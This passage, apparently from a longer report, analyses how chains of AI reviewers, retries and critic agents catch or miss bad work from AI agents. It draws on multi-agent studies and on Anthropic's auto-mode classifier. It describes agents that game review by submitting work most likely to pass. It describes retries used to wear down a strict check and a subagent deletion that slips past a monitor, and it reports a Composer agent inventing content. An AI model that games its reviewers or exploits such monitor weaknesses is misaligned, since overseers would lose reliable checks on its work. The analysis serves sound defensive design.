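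The same study shows why an organisation should test extra reviewers before adding them. On one set of mathematics problems, replacing one AI judge with a majority of nine votes raised the acceptance rate from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent for correct answers and from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent for wrong ones. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the accepted answers became slightly less reliable. A third of the wrong answers had fooled at least six of the eight judges in the pool. But on the science questions, nine votes improved the final results by up to 4.8 points.

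A different kind of reviewer may be more useful than another of the same kind. Berger and colleagues calculate that a machine somewhat less accurate than people can still be a better second vote than another person, if people's errors are closely correlated with each other but not with the machine's.

The pilot also needs repeating when the worker changes. Iyengar found that 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs written by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, passed a fixed set of tests, compared with 31 per cent of those written by GPT-4o. Both models are old, but the pattern probably still holds, because a stronger worker makes fewer mistakes and those that remain are harder to spot.

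### How retries loosen a strict rule

Many agent systems return rejected work to the worker, which revises it and submits it again. If the worker can resubmit until the work is approved, a strict chain of reviewers becomes partly a polyarchy, because only one submission needs to pass.

In the running example, a hierarchy of two accepts 9 per cent of bad work. If a worker submits five versions that are all bad, and the reviewers judge each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is

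1 − (1 − 0.09)^5 = 0.38

This is the formula for five parallel chains of two, although the organisation employs only two reviewers. With no limit on attempts, bad work is certain to pass eventually.

Resubmitting identical work to the same AI reviewer rarely changes the verdict, since repeated runs of one model nearly always agree. The risk is that a revised version will win approval without removing the fault. When a revision does remove the fault, the organisation keeps work it would otherwise have lost.

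Suppose each new version has an even chance of being good. After one attempt, the hierarchy has accepted a good version 32 per cent of the time and a bad one 4.5 per cent. After five, these figures are 79 and 11 per cent. Retries deliver more work, but 12 per cent of what the reviewers accept is still bad. Iyengar gives the general formula. If a is the chance that an attempt is both good and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then the chance of ending with good work after N attempts is

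(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

More attempts can bring this up to a/s, here 88 per cent, but no further.

In practice, tasks differ in difficulty, and a growing share of later attempts goes to tasks the worker cannot do. Suppose a worker has 200 tasks, and every attempt is good on 100 of them and bad on the other 100. With equal stakes, the example's hierarchy produces these results.

| Attempt | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Net gain |
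|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 9.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.8 | −3.8 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 6.2 | −5.1 |

The organisation should allow at most three attempts, or two if each attempt uses a lot of resources. It should allow only one attempt if a bad piece does five times as much harm as a good one does good.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code written by AI models of the time. Each model kept trying until its program passed a standard set of tests, and the researchers then used a much larger set to check whether the program was correct. When wrong programs were penalised, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even though attempts were free, and for a weak model it could be zero. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often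 they tried, because too many of the programs that passed the standard tests were wrong.

An organisation that allows retries should usually make its reviewers stricter, as Sah and Stiglitz recommend for any polyarchy. A false rejection then costs a round of work instead of the whole project, while each false acceptance ends the search. Iyengar's results for agents fixing real software bugs fit this advice. With only one attempt, an AI check that rejected low-scoring fixes reduced the share of bugs resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because it threw away correct fixes with nothing to replace them. The best policy used no check for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one from four onwards. (That comparison counted a wrong fix as no worse than no fix.)

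The organisation should also limit the number of attempts and tell reviewers which submissions are new versions of rejected work. In auto mode, the agent can look for a safer way to proceed after a block, but the system escalates to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### Two systems that combine vetoes with retries

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for analysing financial data. A planning agent writes a plan and the criteria for judging the result, and the user approves both. Other agents write and run the code. Separate critics check the code, the charts and the final output, using models from different companies than the agents that write the code. Any critic can veto work within its speciality, and the team then tries again.

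Users accepted the result in 481 of 522 sessions. The work passed the critics at the first attempt in 130 of these, after objections from the code or chart critic in 344, and after objections from the final critic in 7. In the other 41 sessions (7.9 per cent), users rejected work that every critic had approved. The extra rounds accounted for 38.6 per cent of the computing charges and 21.8 per cent of the processing time across the 392 sessions with retries.

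The data don't establish Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' conclusion that the critics cut the error rate from 75 to 7.9 per cent. The 75 per cent is the share of sessions in which a critic objected, and some of those objections may have been mistaken. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure false rejections. Users may also have accepted work with errors they didn't notice.

The data also do not show that the critics err independently. The researchers multiply the share of sessions that needed correction by the share that escaped each layer of critics, and the product matches the 7.9 per cent of sessions (41 of 522) that users rejected. But they calculated each layer's rate from the sessions that reached it, so the product has to match whether or not the errors are independent.

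A small comparison is more encouraging. When matching invoices to recorded expenses, a single agent was right in 6 of 10 trials and the full system in 18 of 20. With so few trials, two equally accurate systems would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 8 per cent of the time. Besides critics, the full system included a planner and several specialised agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the review arrangement.

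The long sessions raise the problem of hidden polyarchy. In 109 of them, the team needed at least six extra rounds. If a critic as fallible as the running example's reviewer judged each of seven bad versions afresh, it would pass at least one 92 per cent of the time. It would be useful to test whether users rejected a larger share of the sessions that took many rounds.

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) studies a system that writes documents. A Composer drafts the text from source materials. A Corroborator checks the draft's claims against the sources and returns the draft if any claim lacks support. A Critic then scores the argument out of 100 and sends back drafts that score below the pass mark, usually 85. The software gives the Critic no way to retrieve the sources, so it must judge the argument without them.

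The system completed 327 of 474 projects, at an average cost of $0.29. The Corroborator judged that 52 per cent of 733 documents contained unsupported claims. Projects took an average of 4.3 rounds. In the 98 projects with full records, the Critic's score rose by 25 points between the first and last drafts.

These figures describe how the system behaved but don't show that its verdicts were right. Waites takes the nearly even split between acceptance and rejection as a sign of genuine quality control, but deciding by coin toss would also produce a nearly even split. The Critic whose approval the Composer needed also gave the rising scores, so they could reflect better documents or a closer match to what the Critic tends to approve. The study has no control group, and all the agents used models from one family. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction.

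In its most striking case, the Composer was asked to summarise the themes of a literature review, but the source contained only search results, so it could not do the task honestly. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. A plain list of the search results passed the Corroborator but scored 28. An explicit refusal with four alternative proposals scored 85. Waites describes the refusal as uninstructed and attributes it to the review structure. However, the Composer's standing instructions forbade fabrication, and it had access to material about institutional design, so the structure may not fully explain the refusal.

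Both systems divide the reviewing by subject, which changes how much protection a second reviewer adds. The Critic cannot detect an invented source, so only one reviewer can catch an invented claim, even though the document needs two approvals. Suppose half of bad work has one kind of fault and half has another, and each of two specialists catches 70 per cent of its own kind and none of the other. Together they pass 30 per cent of bad work, whereas two independent generalists who each catch 70 per cent of all bad work pass 9 per cent. The specialists would each have to catch 91 per cent of their own kind to do as well.

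### When every reviewer has the wrong objective

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say that, in the 41 sessions that users rejected, some of the work correctly carried out a misunderstood request and some ignored a special case, such as the dates of a company's fiscal year. The critics judged the work against criteria that did not capture what the user wanted, and no arrangement of reviewers can fix that problem.

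Suppose that a third of the bad work in the running example meets the reviewers' criteria but not the user's purpose. Each reviewer approves 80 per cent of this work, the same share as for good work, and 5 per cent of the other bad work. A reviewer still approves 30 per cent of bad work overall, but a hierarchy of two now accepts 21.5 per cent of it instead of 9 per cent. Making the reviewers better at applying their criteria eventually increases the share of bad work accepted, because perfect reviewers would accept all the work that meets the criteria but not the purpose, which is 33 per cent of the bad work. No voting rule can separate this work from good work, because both receive the same pattern of votes.

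Delegation makes such mistakes more likely, because each agent may see only the instructions it received from the one above. Suppose a user asks an orchestrator agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code project), and it tells a subagent to delete every branch older than a month, including shared ones. Anthropic explains that a classifier watching only the subagent would treat this instruction as the user's, so the deletion would look authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the instruction when the orchestrator issues it, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's own words. Even then, the classifier can misread those words. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

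At least one reviewer therefore needs a standard or evidence that doesn't come through the same chain. It could compare the work with the user's original request, run the program on real data, or check a total against bank records. Using a model from another company is not enough if it receives the same mistaken criteria. The independent reviewer also needs a veto, since two reviewers with the wrong objective would outvote it on a committee of three. Checking the plan before work begins takes less work than finding the mistake at the end, so it makes sense for a user to approve the criteria first. Users can overlook mistakes in a plan too, however.

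A pilot can have the same flaw. If the people who label the test cases use the same mistaken criteria as the reviewers, the reviewers will appear accurate and the organisation will be too confident in the arrangement it chooses. The labels should come from the person the work is for, or from what happened when someone used the work.

### Workers that aim to pass review

So far we have assumed that the worker's mistakes are accidental. But a worker that aims to pass review, perhaps because its training rewarded approval, will submit the bad work that reviewers are most likely to accept, so the error rates measured in an ordinary pilot no longer apply.

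In the earlier example with imitations, a hierarchy of two reviewers accepts 21 per cent of bad projects. If the worker submits only the imitations, which each reviewer approves 90 per cent of the time, the same hierarchy accepts 81 per cent of them, even though the reviewers are just as able as before.

The pilot should therefore include work designed to deceive the reviewers. Anthropic had the safety organisation Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, then strengthened the classifier against those that succeeded. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

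Reviewers can also ignore the worker's own account of what it did. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to classify a dangerous command as safe. The classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it also received the explanations and the results of earlier actions. But without them, it sometimes cannot determine where the agent found a detail such as a job number.

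Retries are more dangerous with such a worker, because each rejection, especially one with reasons, helps it find a version that will pass. Even if it learned nothing, an agent with a 17 per cent chance of passing on each of three independent attempts would succeed 43 per cent of the time. But withholding reasons entirely would make it harder for an honest worker to correct its mistakes. An organisation can instead explain its routine reviewers' objections and keep a final check whose criteria and verdicts the worker never sees.

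The case for a hierarchy is also stronger when the worker is aiming to pass review. In a polyarchy it needs to fool only one reviewer, while in a hierarchy it has to fool them all with the same piece of work. The hierarchy is a real obstacle only if its reviewers have different weaknesses.
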